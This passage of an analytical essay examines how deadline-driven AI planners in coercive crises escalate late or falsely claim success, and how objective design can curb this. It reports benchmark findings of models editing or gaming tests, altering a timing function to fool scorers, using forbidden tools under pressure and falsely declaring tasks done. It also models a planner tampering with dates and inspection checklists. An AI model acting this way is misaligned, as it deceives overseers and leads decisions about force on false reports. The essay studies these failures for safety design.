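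For a campaign that lasts days or weeks, the turn-based games are probably the better guide to the information a planner has about time, because the planner's orders and reports are dated and each day's decision resembles a turn. A planner that has to answer a target's offer within minutes is more like the negotiators.

### Newer models and dated demands

Developers have already released successors to the models in these experiments, and Payne warned that newer versions might behave differently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) extends the testing of frontier models beyond escalation to nuclear proliferation and arms control. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved differently in the same tournament, which is a reason to test each new model separately.

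None of the four experiments gave one side a demand with a date and then let the crisis continue after that date. In the island game, such a test would set the deadline at day 10 but run to day 20. The target could leave at any time and would gain something by leaving, and a general war would do both sides far more harm than the island was worth. Half of the planners would have an objective that counted only a withdrawal by day 10, and the other half would have the same objective without the date. If the date caused late escalation, only the first group would strike more often on days 8 to 10. Running the game past day 10 would also show how many of the targets still there would have left on day 11 or 12 without a strike.

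## When would a planner claim success before the other side has complied?

In the simulated crises, a program counted the territory, so no player could gain by reporting a victory it had not won. A real government would rely on reports to learn whether the island was clear. Its planner might write some of those reports, decide what they measure, or advise the cabinet on whether to accept the situation they describe. The plan that ended in three days of strikes was based on the assumption that the planner could not falsely claim a withdrawal. Without that assumption, the planner could also score 1 by day 10 by making such a claim.

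A planner claims success prematurely when it reports or accepts compliance that has not really happened or will not last. The claim can be a lie, but it can also consist entirely of true statements.

### Why compliance is hard to see on a given day

Biddle's point that everyone can see when compellence has worked is true of a finished withdrawal, but on day 10 the withdrawal may be incomplete. Suppose that by that evening 900 of the garrison's 1,000 soldiers have sailed, 60 are waiting on the dock, and 40 have put on police uniforms to keep order until the island's own officials return. Whether the target "has withdrawn" depends on a definition that the ultimatum may not contain.

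It is also hard to prove that every soldier has left. One photograph of a soldier shows that the withdrawal is incomplete, but to confirm that it is complete, inspectors would have to search the whole island, and any remaining soldiers could keep them out of some roads and buildings. If the search takes two days, a target that leaves on day 9 has complied in time, but nobody can confirm it until day 11.

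Finally, the target can reverse a withdrawal. Ships that sailed on day 10 can turn around on day 11, and it may take weeks to find out whether they will. With a fixed deadline, someone has to judge compliance on the evidence available that day, and the planner's entire score depends on that judgment.

### Four ways to succeed too early

The planner could accept a token concession, like the partial withdrawal that American officials feared Iraq would make in January 1991. A planner with the bare objective would accept such an offer if it counted as a withdrawal. It might also propose one, for example by suggesting that 100 soldiers stay behind as technical staff.

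If the planner helps to define "withdrawn", it could choose a measure that is easy to satisfy, such as the number of troopships that have left port. Departing ships are a good sign of withdrawal unless someone is manipulating the count. A target that learns what the planner is counting can send the ships away half empty. The planner then gets its reward and the target keeps the island, without the two sides having to agree on this or even communicate.

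A correct report can also mislead because of its timing. If the last soldiers sail at noon on day 10 and the planner reports a withdrawal at 6 p.m., the report is correct. But the planner loses nothing if the same soldiers land again on day 12, so it has no reason to look for signs that they will return or to keep ships nearby to stop them.

The crudest method is to alter the clock or the test for compliance. The planner might backdate a report, move the cut-off to another time zone, or edit the checklist that inspectors use. This requires access to the records. It is the only one of the four methods that always involves tampering, so an auditor who looked for false statements could miss the other three.

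### NATO's deadline to Yugoslavia in October 1998

Governments accept incomplete compliance too, sometimes for good reasons. During 1998 the Yugoslav army and Serbian police fought the Kosovo Liberation Army, an ethnic Albanian guerrilla force, and drove well over 200,000 people from their homes. In September the UN Security Council demanded a ceasefire and told Yugoslavia to withdraw the security units that were repressing civilians. The American envoy Richard Holbrooke got President Slobodan Milošević to agree to comply and to admit 2,000 unarmed international verifiers. Just then, on October 13, NATO authorized air strikes that could begin in about four days.

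When the four days were nearly over, too few forces had left, and NATO extended the deadline to October 27. Two of its generals went to Belgrade to settle which units had to go. Shortly before the new deadline, more than 4,000 special police left Kosovo, and other units began returning to barracks. NATO judged this enough to hold off air strikes, but it left the strike order in force and did not declare that Yugoslavia had fully complied.

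Little of this lasted. The guerrillas, who had not signed the agreement, moved back into areas the police had left, and attacks by both sides increased. Yugoslav forces returned in greater numbers than the agreement allowed. In January 1999 they killed about 45 Kosovo Albanians in the village of Račak. Peace talks in France failed, the verifiers left on March 20, and NATO began a 78-day bombing campaign on March 24.

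The decision in October was still defensible. Tens of thousands of people were living in the open as winter approached, and the pause allowed many of them to find shelter. Several allies were also reluctant to bomb without the Security Council's authorization. But on October 27 it was much easier to count the police who had left than to check whether the repression had ended, and the verification mission had barely started to form. An objective that rewarded sufficient withdrawal by that date would have recorded a success, and nothing in the following five months could have changed the score.

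NATO also openly moved its own deadline from October 17 to October 27, which it had the authority to do. A planner that made the same change in its records would have been tampering with the deadline.

### What AI agents do when the honest route is blocked

Most of the evidence on false success by AI agents comes from programming, where an automatic test usually determines whether the work is finished. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, a function that should return 2 might have to return 3 to pass. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A correct program would fail, so a model could pass only by cheating.

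GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of tasks from real software projects when the researchers changed one expected answer, and on 54 percent when they kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. On short, self-contained problems with one changed answer, it cheated only 2.9 percent of the time. Some models edited the tests despite the ban. Others wrote programs that detected the test and returned whatever result it required, or redefined "equal" so that every comparison was true.

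Stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92 percent to 1 percent on short problems, but only from 66 to 54 percent on the larger projects. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but the models did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Zhong and colleagues also let the models stop and refer a faulty task to a human, which a planner that can report only success or failure cannot do. This option lowered GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent and that of another OpenAI model, o3, from 49 to 12 percent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

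The clearest example of an altered clock comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. According to Zhong and colleagues, METR reported in 2025 that frontier models cheated on its research engineering tasks in increasingly sophisticated ways. One method was to replace the function that reports the time, which tricked the scoring program. The models changed a measurement of elapsed time, not a deadline, but a planner with access to its own records could alter a date in the same way.

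A planner under time pressure might also break a rule to get a result. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models in simulated workplaces. Each model had a permitted tool and a forbidden tool for the same task, and was explicitly warned about the harm the forbidden tool would cause. The permitted tool always returned an error. In the time-pressure condition, the model received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages describing closer deadlines, worse consequences of delay and more frequent progress checks.

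On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 percent of scenarios without pressure and 46.4 percent under time pressure. When asked whether they were allowed to use it, they said no more than 99 percent of the time. Some of the increase may come from the length of the test, because runs without pressure had one round and runs with pressure had up to 13. If o3 had an independent 2.2 percent chance of using the tool in each round, it would do so in about 25 percent of 13-round runs, twice the 12.6 percent that Sehwag and colleagues measured. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives 39 percent, but its actual rate was 80 percent, so extra opportunities alone are unlikely to explain that result.

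The study also found little sign of a last-minute rush. Across all six kinds of pressure, an average of 58 percent of the violations came before the second message, and only 1.4 percent came after the last. Time pressure did not stand out, since the averages for the other five kinds ranged from 42.8 to 49.0 percent. The models seem to have reacted more to pressure in general, or to the repeated errors, than to an approaching deadline.

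Tool names also mattered. OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 15.8 percent of scenarios when its name suggested harm and in 59.3 percent when its name was harmless, although the warnings were the same. Sehwag and colleagues did not test false reports, but a planner would file a false report with the same harmlessly named "confirm withdrawal" command that it uses for a true one.

### Agents that stop too soon

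An agent can also report success by mistake. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* described a failure in which several instances of Claude worked on one piece of software in turn, and a later instance would see that earlier ones had made progress and declare the job done. A planner that takes over on day 9 and reads that 900 soldiers have sailed might make the same error. The remedy would be a clear list of what remains to be done. A planner that knowingly made a false claim to get the reward would need a different remedy.

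Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush near its text limit, so Anthropic cleared the text and let the model start afresh. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites this tendency as an example of how assumptions about a model can become outdated when a better one arrives.

Newer models do better, but the problem remains. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim to have completed a task, even though it behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide to a still newer model, includes advice for when the model ends its turn before the work is done. A supervisor who sees only that the planner has stopped could mistake this for a claim of success, though the two are different.

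### From software tests to a garrison

These experiments suggest that an agent will sometimes satisfy the check without doing the work, especially if it can influence the check and honest attempts have failed. They don't show how often a government's planner would do this. GPT-5's rate was 2.9 percent on one set of coding tasks and 76 percent on another. Both benchmarks also made honest success impossible, whereas steady pressure on the island has a 10 percent chance of working even on the last day.

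Faking a withdrawal would probably be harder for a planner than editing a test is for a coding agent, because satellites, journalists and the island's residents would all provide independent evidence. The target may also contradict a false claim, as Tehran did in July 2026 when it denied that the talks Trump described were taking place. But a target that has made a token concession wants the coercer to accept that concession, so it will confirm the planner's report of success.

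The people who check the report may want to believe it too. A cabinet that dreads ordering a bombardment is likely to be less critical of evidence that it no longer has to. The coding experiments may understate this danger because their results were checked by a testing program, which has no stake in the outcome.

How well a check works also depends on what it examines. Zhong and colleagues asked language models to spot cheating in records of the agents' work. These monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on short problems, but only 42 to 65 percent on larger software projects. Checking a partial withdrawal under disputed terms is probably more like checking the larger projects, though the percentages do not carry over.

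### Adding a false claim to the island example

Suppose the planner can now take a third action on any day, falsely claiming that the target has left. With probability p, the claim passes the government's check and earns the full reward of 1. Otherwise, the case ends with a reward of 0. Pressure and strikes work as before.

The planner never makes a false claim before day 10 unless the claim is certain to pass. Claiming today is worth p, while applying pressure today and claiming tomorrow is worth 0.1 + 0.9p, which is more than p whenever p is below 1. The deadline therefore produces late false claims for much the same reason that it produces late strikes. Both actions give up all later chances, so the planner leaves them until the end.

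If p is 0.6, the claim is the best action on day 10, because a strike is worth only 0.3. On day 9 the planner compares:

pressure: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64

strike: 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.60

The planner applies pressure on that day and on every earlier day. It never strikes, because a strike is better only when another try tomorrow is worth less than 0.5, and the prospect of a false claim keeps that value at 0.6 or above.

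If p is 0.4, the claim is still best on day 10, but the values on day 9 change:

pressure: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46

strike: 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50

The planner now strikes on day 9 and claims success on day 10 if the island is still occupied. Pressure and a strike are tied at 0.55 on day 8, so the choice of pressure in the table below is an assumption. Between 0.3 and 0.4, the planner strikes on days 8 and 9 and claims success on day 10. Below 0.3, a false claim is worth less than a strike even on the last day, so the planner returns to the original three days of strikes.

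| Chance that a false claim passes | Actions on days 8, 9 and 10 | Real withdrawal | General war | False claim accepted | Still occupied, no success recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Pressure, pressure, claim | 61% | 0% | 23% | 15% |
| 0.4 | Pressure, strike, claim | 70% | 9% | 9% | 13% |
| 0.2 | Strike, strike, strike | 77% | 17% | 0% | 6% |

(Rounding keeps some rows from adding up to exactly 100 percent.)

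With the weakest check, the target leaves in 61 percent of cases, compared with 65 percent under ten days of pressure, because the planner uses the last day to claim success. The recorded results, however, show a success rate of 84.5 percent and no wars, so an official who saw only those would think the plan better than any without false claims.

Suppose the government discovers this and improves its inspections until p falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The false successes disappear and real withdrawals become more common, but the risk of war rises from zero to 17 percent. The government may not connect the higher risk to its inspections, since it changed only how it verifies reports, not its instructions on the use of force.

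The planner acts on its estimate of p. If it estimates p at 0.6 when the inspectors have secretly reduced p to 0.2, it will keep up the pressure and then make a claim that usually fails. The wrong estimate avoids the strikes, but only until the planner learns how good the inspections are.

Punishing false claims has the same effect as catching more of them. With p at 0.6 and a penalty of 1 for a failed claim, the claim is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, and the planner returns to the three days of strikes. Even a penalty of 0.5 reduces the claim's value to 0.4, which is enough to bring back the strike on day 9.

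Penalizing strikes can also lead the planner to make false claims instead. Suppose the inspections are strict, with p at 0.2, and the government adds a war penalty slightly above 1 to stop the strikes. On day 10, pressure is worth 0.1 and a strike slightly less, so the false claim, worth 0.2, is the best action. The planner makes it in 39 percent of cases. Most of these claims fail, but about 8 percent of all cases end with the government believing that an occupied island is free.

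To discourage both war and false claims of success, the objective has to penalize both. With the war penalty in place and p at 0.2, any penalty above 0.125 for a failed claim makes pressure the best action on all ten days. With p at 0.6, the penalty has to be above 1.25. Better inspections, which lower p, therefore make false claims much easier to discourage, as long as the objective also counts the cost of a war.

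## Which changes to the deadline reduce late escalation?

An objective that penalizes both war and failed claims still gives no credit for anything after day 10, but its author can change that too. The island planner strikes whenever another try tomorrow is worth less than half as much as a withdrawal today. A change therefore prevents strikes if it keeps another try valuable up to the last day or makes striking less attractive.

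As before, pressure works with probability 0.1 each day, and a strike works with probability 0.3 but starts a war with probability 0.2.

### Giving an unresolved case a value

Suppose the objective gives T points, somewhere between 0 and 1, instead of 0 if the target is still there after day 10 and no war has started. T is a terminal value, the worth an objective gives to the situation that exists when the horizon ends. On day 10 the planner compares:

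pressure: 0.1 + 0.9T

strike: 0.3 + 0.5T

The two are equal when T is 0.5. At 0.5 or above, the planner has no reason to strike on day 10 or earlier, when pressure has even more time to work. It keeps up the pressure for all ten days, which clears the island 65 percent of the time and never starts a war. If T is between 0.4 and 0.5, the planner strikes only on day 10, and if T is between 0.2 and 0.4, it strikes on days 9 and 10. Below 0.2, all three strikes remain.

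If the objective awarded T for every outcome other than a timely withdrawal, including war, the planner would still strike on the same three days, because every plan's score would rise but the plans' ranking would not change.

An author can estimate T by asking what would happen after the deadline. Suppose the government would continue the pressure for ten more days and values a withdrawal in that period at 0.8. Pressure has a 65 percent chance of producing one, so T is 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52, just enough to prevent the strikes. Partial-episode bootstrapping, which removed the hopper's final leap, estimates such a value from the agent's own experience.

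Engineers have long used terminal values in model predictive control, a method for running industrial processes and other systems. The controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again. Mulagaleti, Houska and colleagues (2026), in *On Piecewise Quadratic Terminal Costs for MPC*, give the standard form of the problem, in which the controller minimizes

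cost of the first N steps + m(state after step N)

The function m is the terminal cost, which is ideally as close as possible to the cost of continuing forever. *Adaptive Horizon Model Predictive Control and Al'brekht's Method* (2019) recommends using that cost itself where engineers can calculate it accurately. Mulagaleti and colleagues note that engineers often leave out the terminal cost and plan further ahead instead, but that this becomes impractical when parts of a system respond slowly.

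The terminal cost depends on the system's final state, whereas T is the same for every occupied island. A garrison that is loading its ships on day 10 should be worth more than one that has just received a year's supplies. A controller's horizon also moves forward with every new plan. If the island planner's ten days restarted each morning, it would always be on day 1 and would never strike, but it would also never have to finish.

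Hydroelectric planners face a similar problem with the water left in a reservoir. In *Optimal Generation and Transmission Expansion Planning Addressing Short-Term Constraints* (2019), a hard constraint requires every reservoir to finish at its starting level, because the model assigns no value to the future and would otherwise drain the water to save on other power. The alternative is to price each unit of remaining water at the net revenue it could bring in later. *DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower* (2025) describes both methods.

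The value placed on the final state can also be too high. *Management strategies for hydropower plants a simple dynamic programming approach* (2023) sets a penalty for missing water that is larger than what the plant could earn by using it, so the best strategy always ends with a full dam. Setting T too high would have a similar effect on the island. Suppose each day of pressure deducts 0.02 points and the planner may also do nothing. If T is above 0.8, the planner does nothing for all ten days, because a 0.1 chance of gaining less than 0.2 doesn't make up for the deduction. If T is below 0.55, it still strikes on day 10. Whoever writes the objective therefore has to set T between 0.55 and 0.8.

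*Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (2020) describes a common pattern in which a plan stays near an ideal steady state and then leaves it toward the end of the horizon. Control theorists call this departure the leaving arc. Using a fish-harvesting problem, the paper traces it to end conditions that do not match the steady-state values. On the island, the mismatch is that an island still occupied after day 10 is worth 0, even though further pressure could still free it.

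### Letting the reward taper off

A more familiar way to soften a deadline is to give partial credit for lateness. Suppose a withdrawal on day d earns:

1 through day 10

1 − 0.1 × (d − 10) from day 11 to day 19

0 from day 20 onward

A withdrawal on day 11 is then worth 0.9 and one on day 19 is worth 0.1. Backward induction now starts on day 19, when the planner strikes because nothing it does later can earn a reward. It also strikes on each day from 10 to 18. On day 10, another try is worth 0.48, just under half of the full reward. On day 9, another try is worth 0.54, so the planner waits.

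The strikes now fall on days 10 to 19 instead of days 8 to 10. In 39 percent of cases, the planner reaches day 10 before the target has withdrawn, and ten days of strikes then carry a 40 percent risk of war. The overall risk of war is therefore about 15 percent, compared with 17 percent under the hard deadline. The target withdraws by the end of day 10 in 73 percent of cases and by the end of day 19 in 84 percent.

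Moving the hard deadline to day 19 would be safer than using the taper. The planner would use pressure until day 16 and strike on the last three days, with a 6 percent risk of war. The taper gives the planner the same number of days to earn a reward, but the reward shrinks with each day after the tenth, so the planner acts sooner. This makes war more likely, but it gives the government a 73 percent chance of withdrawal by day 10, compared with 65 percent under the later hard deadline.

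The shape of the taper matters more than how gradual it is. The planner never strikes if the reward shrinks by a constant percentage each day and that percentage is below about 9. A reward that falls in a straight line to zero cannot meet this condition, because each daily drop takes a larger share of what is left, from 10 percent on day 11 to half on day 19.

E. Douglas Jensen's time/utility functions are a general way to describe such curves. According to *History of the Time/Utility Function, Utility Accrual Paradigm*, he devised them in 1975 to schedule a missile-defense radar's work in North Dakota, and the first public paper, by Jensen, Locke and Tokuda, followed in 1985. Each task has a function that gives the value of completing it at each possible time. A hard deadline is the special case in which the function is 1 up to the deadline and 0 afterward. Jensen argues in *Time/Utility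 Functions* that a late result usually still has some value, positive or negative.

Ravindran, Li and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Time-Critical Resource Management Using Time/Utility Functions*, identify two weaknesses of ordinary deadlines. A deadline shows how urgent a task is but not how important, so it gives an overloaded computer no basis for choosing which tasks to drop. It also treats every completion before the deadline as equally good. They give examples from an airborne radar and a coastal air-defense system, where the time/utility function for controlling a missile changes during its flight. Choosing the right function matters most when time is short. In their tests with simple deadlines and independent tasks, five scheduling methods performed about equally until the load became heavy.

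A radar scheduler only decides which task to run first, so its curves just have to reflect how much delay matters. The island planner chooses between safe and dangerous ways of finishing its task, and it can respond to the same curve by striking. Ravindran and colleagues also reported that designers were still setting the curves by trial and experience and needed a method for choosing them. A government would have the same difficulty deciding whether day 14 is worth 0.6.

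The taper does little to reduce false claims. If a false report of withdrawal has a 0.6 chance of passing the government's check, the planner still makes one on day 10. Waiting another day would reduce the reward by 10 percent, with only a small chance that pressure would work in that time.

### When the closing time can move

Online auctions offer a natural comparison between fixed and flexible endings. Around 2000, eBay closed each auction at a set time, while Amazon kept extending its auctions until ten minutes had passed without a bid. On both sites, bidders could enter a maximum, and the site would bid for them, no higher than necessary.

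*Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (Roth and Ockenfels, 2002) compared 240 eBay auctions of computers and antiques with 240 on Amazon. On eBay, 89 auctions received a bid in the last minute. On Amazon, only one bid came within a minute of the closing time that applied when it was made, and only 28 auctions ran past their scheduled end. More experienced bidders tended to bid later on eBay and earlier on Amazon, which suggests that they were adapting to the rules.

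Late bidders on eBay risked having their bids arrive after the close, which had happened at least once to 86 percent of those who answered a survey. But 91 percent said they planned to bid late, most of them to avoid a bidding war or keep the price down. A bid in the last seconds on eBay left rivals no time to answer, while on Amazon it gave them at least ten more minutes.

The two sites attracted different buyers and sellers, so comparing them cannot alone isolate the effect of the rule. *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions* (Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth, 2005) randomly assigned participants to different rules. Pairs of bidders competed for an artificial good, and each bidder knew how much cash it would bring them if they won. At first, about 40 percent of bidders bid late in every version with both early and late bidding, but by the eighteenth auction that share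 differed greatly between versions.

| Ending rule | Chance that a late bid arrives | Late bidders by auction 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed close | 100% | about 80% |
| Fixed close | 80% | about 50% |
| Close extends after a late bid | 80% | about 10% |

The risk that a late bid would be lost discouraged some participants from bidding late, but the extending close discouraged far more. It also led people to bid seriously sooner. Among experienced bidders, the price before the late stage had reached over 90 percent of its final level under the extending close, compared with less than 50 percent under a fixed close with no lost bids.

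This is strong evidence that people adapt to an ending rule, but the auctions resemble only some late escalations. Bidders wait because a late move prevents a reply, and escalating on the last turn of Payne's nuclear games also prevented one. In the island example, the planner strikes late because nothing after day 10 counts, and it would strike late even against a target that never replied. An extension would help only if the planner's objective counted what happened during it.

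### Ending the case at random

Another way to remove a known last day is to end the case at random. After each day without a withdrawal or a war, the case could continue with probability δ and otherwise end with a score of 0. Without either event, it would last 1/(1 − δ) days on average, or ten days if δ is 0.9.

Every day now looks the same to the planner, because the expected time remaining never shrinks. Its best action cannot depend on the date, so it either applies pressure every day or strikes every day. The two policies are worth:

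pressure: 0.1 / (1 − 0.9δ)

strikes: 0.3 / (1 − 0.5δ)

Strikes and pressure are worth the same when δ is 10/11, which gives an average length of 11 days. With a longer average the planner never strikes, and with a shorter one it strikes from the first day. At an average of ten days, strikes are worth 0.545 and pressure 0.526. The difference is small, but choosing strikes brings a 36 percent risk of war, more than twice the risk under the hard deadline. A random ending with the same average length as the original deadline therefore makes the planner escalate immediately instead of late.

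With an average deadline of 12 days, the risk of war falls to zero. But if the planner estimates that pressure has a 0.09 probability of working each day, instead of 0.1, it strikes from the first day and the risk is 37 percent. The same error would not have changed the plan under the hard deadline.

A government can get the same effect without ending its campaign by lottery if it multiplies future rewards by a discount factor γ, which makes the planner behave as if the case continued with probability γ each day. *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls 1/(1 − γ) the implicit prediction horizon and says it plays much the same role as a fixed horizon with no terminal cost. The factor of 0.99 used earlier for deterrence corresponds to an average of 100 days, which is long enough to rule out strikes on the island, but a factor of 0.9 would make the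 planner strike at once.

Experiments with people show both the benefit and the limits of a random ending. In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), 390 students played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Some games ended after a fixed number of rounds. Others continued after each round with a known probability, chosen so that both kinds of game had the same average length.

| Game | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 4 |
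|---|---|---|
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 11% |
| Random ending, four rounds on average | 46% | 35% |

(Results from the fourth match onward, after players had learned the game.)

In the last round of the fixed games, players cooperated about as rarely as people who met only once. They also cooperated less from the start, so the known ending affected behavior well before it arrived. Both kinds of game had the same expected length, so having more rounds to play cannot explain the difference.

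But random endings did not help in every game. Dal Bó tested two games with different payoffs, each with an even chance of continuing after every round, so one more round followed on average. In the first, a player gained 35 points by betraying a cooperative partner and lost 30 in each later round if the partner stopped cooperating. In the second, the gain was 25 and the loss was the same. If the partner would retaliate, betrayal therefore raised a player's expected score in the first game but lowered it in the second. Both players cooperated in only 3 percent of rounds in the first game and 19 percent in the second.

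A follow-up, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had each participant play between 23 and 77 repeated games. Cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience if the payoffs could not support it. This matches the 11-day threshold on the island, since an uncertain future restrains a player only if it is valuable enough. Hiding the length of Chupilkin's attack-or-wait games also did not stop most of the language models from attacking.

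### Charging for war

The fourth change keeps the deadline and adds the war penalty from the original example. Once the penalty is as large as the reward for success, the planner applies pressure on all ten days, as it does with a terminal value of 0.5. But the planner still gets no credit for a withdrawal on day 11, and the penalty can push it toward a false claim.

### When the other side is an adversary

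In the island example, the target's behavior is fixed, but a target that learns about a change to the deadline may act differently. Bidders in an auction share an interest in completing a sale, and both players in a prisoner's dilemma do better if they keep cooperating. The target, however, wants the coercer to give up, so a deadline rule that helps in those settings may give the target a reason to wait.

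Suppose the target discovers that an unresolved case is worth 0.5 to the planner, concludes that no strike is coming, and becomes half as likely to leave on any given day. Ten days of pressure would then succeed 40 percent of the time instead of 65. The planner would also go back to striking on day 10, because with weaker pressure an unresolved case must be worth about 0.56 to prevent a strike. At 0.6, the planner would never strike, even if pressure had no chance of working. Whoever sets this value can therefore prevent a strike without knowing exactly how the target will respond, but can't use it to guarantee that the target leaves.

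A random ending is much less robust. With the same weaker pressure, the average length would have to exceed 26 days instead of 11 to prevent strikes. If the government actually stops its campaign at random, after an average of 12 days, 43 percent of cases end with the island still occupied, even when pressure works as well as before. A target that knows this might hold out longer, which would lower its daily chance of leaving and could lead the planner to strike.

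A taper raises the same concern if the target learns that the coercer will still reward a withdrawal on day 19. With an extending close, the concern is instead that the target might gain another day with an empty promise, whereas an auction bidder who extends the sale must honor the bid if they win. Any extension in a coercive campaign would therefore need to depend on events that the target cannot easily fake.

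The government can keep some of these changes out of the ultimatum. It can publicly demand withdrawal by day 10 while privately instructing its planner to assign some value to an unresolved case. The threat would then depend on whether the target believes the cabinet might order a strike even though the planner would not recommend one.

### Choosing between the changes

The four changes give very different results with the original probabilities and no false claims.

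| Objective | Days with strikes | Target leaves | General war | Case ends with island occupied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard deadline | 8 to 10 | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| Terminal value of 0.5 or more | None | 65% | 0% | 35% |
| Reward tapers to zero | 10 to 19 | 84% | 15% | Under 0.1% |
| Random ending, average 10 days | Every day | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| Random ending, average 12 days | None | 57% | 0% | 43% |
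| War costs 1 point or more | None | 65% | 0% | 35% |

(The taper's figures run to day 19. Ties go to pressure.)

The success rates are not directly comparable, because the taper allows more time, and a government that values an unresolved case will probably continue its campaign. The changes also differ in what the author must do.

| Change | What it fixes | What it leaves | What the designer has to know |
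|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal value | The worthlessness of an occupied island after day 10 | Possible idleness if the value is too high | What an unresolved case is really worth |
| Taper | The sudden loss of all credit after day 10 | Strikes near the point where credit runs out | How much each day of delay costs |
| Random ending | Behavior that depends on the date | Strikes from the first day if the average is too short | How well pressure works compared with strikes |
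| Charge for war | The equal score for war and peaceful failure | The cutoff at day 10 and the appeal of false claims | How bad a war would be and how likely a strike is to start one |

Only the terminal value directly raises the score for an honest report of failure, so it also reduces the incentive to make a false claim. If such a claim has a 0.6 chance of passing, a terminal value of 0.56 is enough to make pressure the better choice on day 10. A random ending can make the problem of false claims worse. If the ending comes after 12 days on average, the planner would make the same claim on the first day, because it might not get another chance.

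The terminal value is the best of the four starting points, but it should not be used alone. Suppose the planner repeats the error that raised the necessary war penalty to 4 points, estimating the chance that a strike starts a war at 0.05 instead of 0.2. A terminal value alone would then have to reach 0.8 to prevent late strikes, and at that level the planner may stop applying pressure. A terminal value of 0.5 combined with a charge of 1.5 would also prevent late strikes.

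## Can a deadline depend on conditions and still put pressure on the other side?

A conditional deadline is a time limit that starts, stops or moves according to stated events. Governments sometimes improvise such changes, as NATO did when it gave Yugoslavia ten more days in October 1998. If the ultimatum includes the terms, the target knows how to earn more time and the planner has a clear rule for when time has run out, but the target also knows that the first date is not final.

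### Extensions, event clocks and lapsing authority

The simplest design extends the deadline after verified partial compliance. Suppose the island's deadline moves from day 10 to day 13 if inspectors confirm by the end of day 7 that half the garrison has sailed. A target that has gone this far is probably more likely to finish, so suppose each further day of pressure works with probability 0.25 instead of 0.1. Without the extension, the planner keeps up the pressure on days 8 and 9 and strikes on day 10. The target leaves in 61 percent of these cases, and 11 percent end in war. With the extension, the planner doesn't strike until day 13, the target leaves in 83 percent of cases, and 5 percent end in war.

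These figures hold only if the target does not slow down once it has more time. If the extension halves its daily chance of leaving, to 0.125, the planner strikes on days 11, 12 and 13, and the risk of war rises to 23 percent. The target leaves in 68 percent of cases, still more often than without the extension, but the risk of war has doubled.

An event clock counts only certain days. It might start when the harbor is clear of mines and stop during storms. It could also stop on any day when at least 100 of the 1,000 soldiers on the island leave for good. The target could stop it this way for at most ten days, because by then the island would be empty. Such a clock prevents an exchange from being judged while it is still under way, as quiescence search does in chess.

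If the deadline is a lapse of authority, the planner's permission to act ends on day 10 and the decision returns to the cabinet. The cabinet can then continue the blockade, negotiate or order a strike itself, so reaching day 10 does not count as a failure for the planner.

A returned case again needs a terminal value of at least 0.5. If it scores 0, the planner strikes on days 8 to 10 as before, whatever the rules call the outcome. If only the permission to strike lapses after day 7, the planner strikes earlier, as it did under the ban on late strikes.

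Even then, the planner may have a reason to act before its authority lapses. Suppose the objective counts any withdrawal the cabinet later achieves, and the planner estimates the cabinet's chance of success at 30 percent. The planner then strikes on days 9 and 10, with a 13 percent overall risk of war, because it expects a better score from striking than from leaving the case to the cabinet. The government can prevent this by giving every returned case the same fixed score, say 0.6. But then the planner gains nothing by improving a case before returning it, since a garrison about to leave scores the same as one that has just received supplies. Pending orders also have to lapse, or the planner could give an order on day 9 for a strike on day 11.

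### Writing the terms as a formula

Engineers write timed instructions for robots in temporal logic, a formal language for the order and timing of events. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning (2021)* explains that a common version can express "eventually visit region A" but cannot add a time limit such as "in 10 minutes". An order to "eventually leave the island" has the same flaw that Schelling found in a demand without a date, because the target can always stay another day without breaking it.

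Vasile, Aksaray and Belta (2016), in *Time Window Temporal Logic*, describe a language that includes such limits. Let F mean that no foreign soldier is on the island. The demand that the island become clear and stay clear for two days, all by day 12, is then:

[H²F]^[0, 12]

H² means that F must hold for two days, and the second pair of brackets gives the window in which this must happen. To allow for lateness, the author adds τ days to the end of the window:

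[H²F]^[0, 12 + τ]

The smallest τ that makes the statement true measures how far the deadline has to move for the task to succeed. If the island is clear from day 13 to day 15, τ is 3. If it is clear from day 8 to day 10, τ is −2, which means the target finished two days early. A government could limit the delay it accepts by requiring τ to be no more than 6. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis (2022)* similarly measures lateness against a maximum allowable amount.

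The withdrawal must hold for two days, so one that lasts an afternoon doesn't count. This requirement is also why the window runs to day 12. If the window closed on day 10, the garrison would have to be gone by day 8, and a hard deadline would bring the strikes forward, as it did when the target needed two days to load its ships.

When a demand has several parts, its author has to decide how to combine their delays. Vasile and colleagues use only the largest delay (τ), so if the troops leave three days late, the target can also return its prisoners three days late without increasing the combined delay. *Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications (2021)* adds the delays together, so the same late return raises the total from 3 to 6. The sum is better for coercion because every late part counts against the target, even when another part is just as late.

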